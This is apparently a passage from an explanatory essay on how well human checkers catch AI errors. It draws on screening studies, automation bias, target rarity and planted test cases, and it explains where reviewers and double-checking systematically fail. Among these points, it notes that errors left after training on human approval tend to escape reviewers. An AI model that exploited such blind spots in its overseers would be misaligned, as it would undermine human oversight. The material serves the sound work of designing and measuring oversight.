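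To catch 80% of errors while wrongly rejecting only 2% of correct answers, a checker needs a *d′* of 2.9, which requires more skill at the task or better evidence. A test that counts only caught errors doesn't show whether a checker has this ability or just objects to everything.

### Adding a second checker

Suppose a second person with the same 40% catch rate also reviews all 1,000 outputs. Counting only missed errors, each person lets through 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, or 60%. If their misses are independent, 36% of the errors, or 18, get past both. If they miss the same errors, all 30 get past both, as many as with one checker.

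Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) used the same two limits in *Errors in visual search*, where people searched each image twice for a letter T. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if people always miss the same targets. Misses of clearly visible letters were almost entirely random, but people more often missed the same letters twice when a noisy background made them hard to see. A second look may therefore help least with subtle errors.

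Most pairs of checkers will fall between the limits. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong outputs are so convincing that nobody rejects them, and each checker independently catches two-thirds of the other 30. Each checker still has a catch rate of 40%, but together they let about 23 errors through. Adding a third checker would reduce that only to about 21, because the 20 convincing errors would remain. If the checkers were fully independent on all 50 outputs, adding a third would reduce the number from 18 to about 11.

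#### Who gets the final say

The second checker can also wrongly override correct outputs, so the result depends on what happens when the two checkers disagree. The table assumes that checkers work independently and that each one catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One checker | 30 | 19 | 49 |
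| Two checkers, either can override | 18 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Two checkers, both must agree to override | 42 | 0.4 | 42.4 |
| Two checkers, a third settles disagreements | 32.4 | 1.1 | 33.5 |

Letting either of two checkers override the system catches the most system errors but leaves more errors in total than no check. Having a third person settle disagreements leaves the fewest errors in total, mainly because it removes nearly all the false overrides, and that person reviews only about 61 of the 1,000 outputs. It still lets through slightly more of the system's errors than a single checker does, which matters if those errors are the dangerous ones.

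*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports the same trade-off in a Dutch breast screening programme, where a second reader raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and recalls from 30 to 36 per 1,000. Most of the additional women recalled did not have cancer.

#### Why shared advice makes checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers who see the same wrong answer with the same plausible explanation have the same reason to accept it, so they tend to miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. If the second checker can also see that the first approved the output, the approval looks like additional evidence, although the first may simply have followed the AI.

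Skitka ran a flight simulator experiment with 48 two-person crews and 48 students working alone to test whether a second person helps catch errors. Everyone had an automated aid that sometimes failed. On average, they followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six events it failed to announce. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number, but the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they couldn't monitor full-time. Explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced the wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but didn't reduce missed events.

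Checkers who work separately can catch many more errors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent searchers.

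In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks supposedly left by a partner. The marks were correct for most of the session and then stopped appearing. Second searchers spent less time on each image than first searchers (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but when the marks stopped, they found about as many targets as people working alone. However, Cymek never showed them a wrong mark, and nobody in these experiments was a specialist.

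Specialists seem more likely to flag a case when they can see that a colleague has flagged it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. The screening centres also differed in other ways, and hiding the first decision had no clear effect on how many cancers they found. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could.

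An organisation that pays for two checkers should therefore have at least one of them judge the case without seeing the AI's answer or the other checker's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly argues for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. But an unaided judgement may be of little use on tasks too hard to do alone.

Hiding the AI's advice from a second reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent check, because people with similar training overlook similar things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the errors left after an AI is trained on human approval are hard for human reviewers to catch, and a second reviewer may be no more likely than the first to notice them.

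### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, but so far this section has held the catch rate fixed while changing the error rate. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, non-experts searched cluttered images for tools. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the share of targets missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

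Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. They also wrongly recalled more of the healthy women in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

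The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

Detection can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game searching for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

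In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) attributes much of the effect to a change in how readily people report a target. People miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, and the reverse happens when targets are very common.

A reader study in which 30% of the advice is wrong may overstate both the catch rate and the false override rate that the same experts would have with a system that errs once in 1,000 cases. Suppose a checker in such a study catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. Suppose also that in daily work the checker is just as good at telling right from wrong but more reluctant to object. If the catch rate falls to 20%, signal detection theory predicts a false override rate of about 0.4%.

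If a system makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, a checker with the error rates from the study would miss 60 of them and add about 2,000 new ones. At the rates from daily work, the checker would miss 80 and add about 400. The study would overstate how many errors the checker catches and, by a factor of about five, how many they add. In both cases, more errors remain after the check than the system made by itself.

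A person checking a good AI system may still see mostly errors if they review only the cases it flags. Kim and colleagues calculated, for example, that 162 of 180 aneurysm flags would be false alarms. A checker who sees so many false alarms may become too ready to dismiss a flag, so a reader study with mostly correct advice would understate the risk of dismissing a real aneurysm.

### Planting test cases in daily work

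Airports can measure how well screeners find rare threats on the job. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then finds out whether they caught it, and the system records the result. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under European rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low and make them pass a test before they return to work. The added images also mean that screeners see threats more often, which may keep them more alert.

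Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the projected threats. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* cites a 2015 internal test in which US airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items. This gap shows why an airport shouldn't treat a hit rate on projected images as the share of real threats it would stop. But it doesn't show that projection exaggerates performance, because the tests took place in different countries and may have covered different parts of the checkpoint.

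Some projected threats are also easy to recognise as fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw these problems in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to spot these problems could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

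A hospital or AI company could plant wrong outputs among the ones its staff check and count how many they miss. It has good reason not to rely on the staff's own impressions of how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

Suppose a checker reviews 200 outputs a day and the system makes one error in 1,000. 100 real errors would take 500 working days to appear, and the organisation would still have to identify them. If the organisation planted two errors a day, it would have 100 known errors in 50 working days, enough to estimate the catch rate fairly precisely. It could then see whether the rate falls late in a shift or after a software update. To measure false overrides as well, it could add outputs that look surprising but are correct, as *Measuring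 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends.

In this example, planted errors would outnumber real ones ten to one, so the result would describe a checker who meets an error about once in 90 outputs instead of once in 1,000. If the planting continues, it may help by keeping the checker more alert to real errors, but it may also make the checker more ready to object to everything. In laboratory searches by non-experts, Chen and Howe planted targets to raise the share of images containing one to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they were better at telling images with a target from images without one than pairs who searched without planted targets.

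The test would also miss the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and a company can't plant a flaw that its own engineers wouldn't recognise. The company would also learn little from single planted outputs about mistakes that emerge only across an agent's whole week of work, when every step looks reasonable on its own.

Planting wrong outputs is risky because a checker who misses one has approved it. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. A hospital would need similar protection to keep a planted diagnosis out of a real patient's record. A company testing whether an engineer catches an AI agent's wrong actions would have to ensure that a planted action couldn't run even if the engineer approved it.
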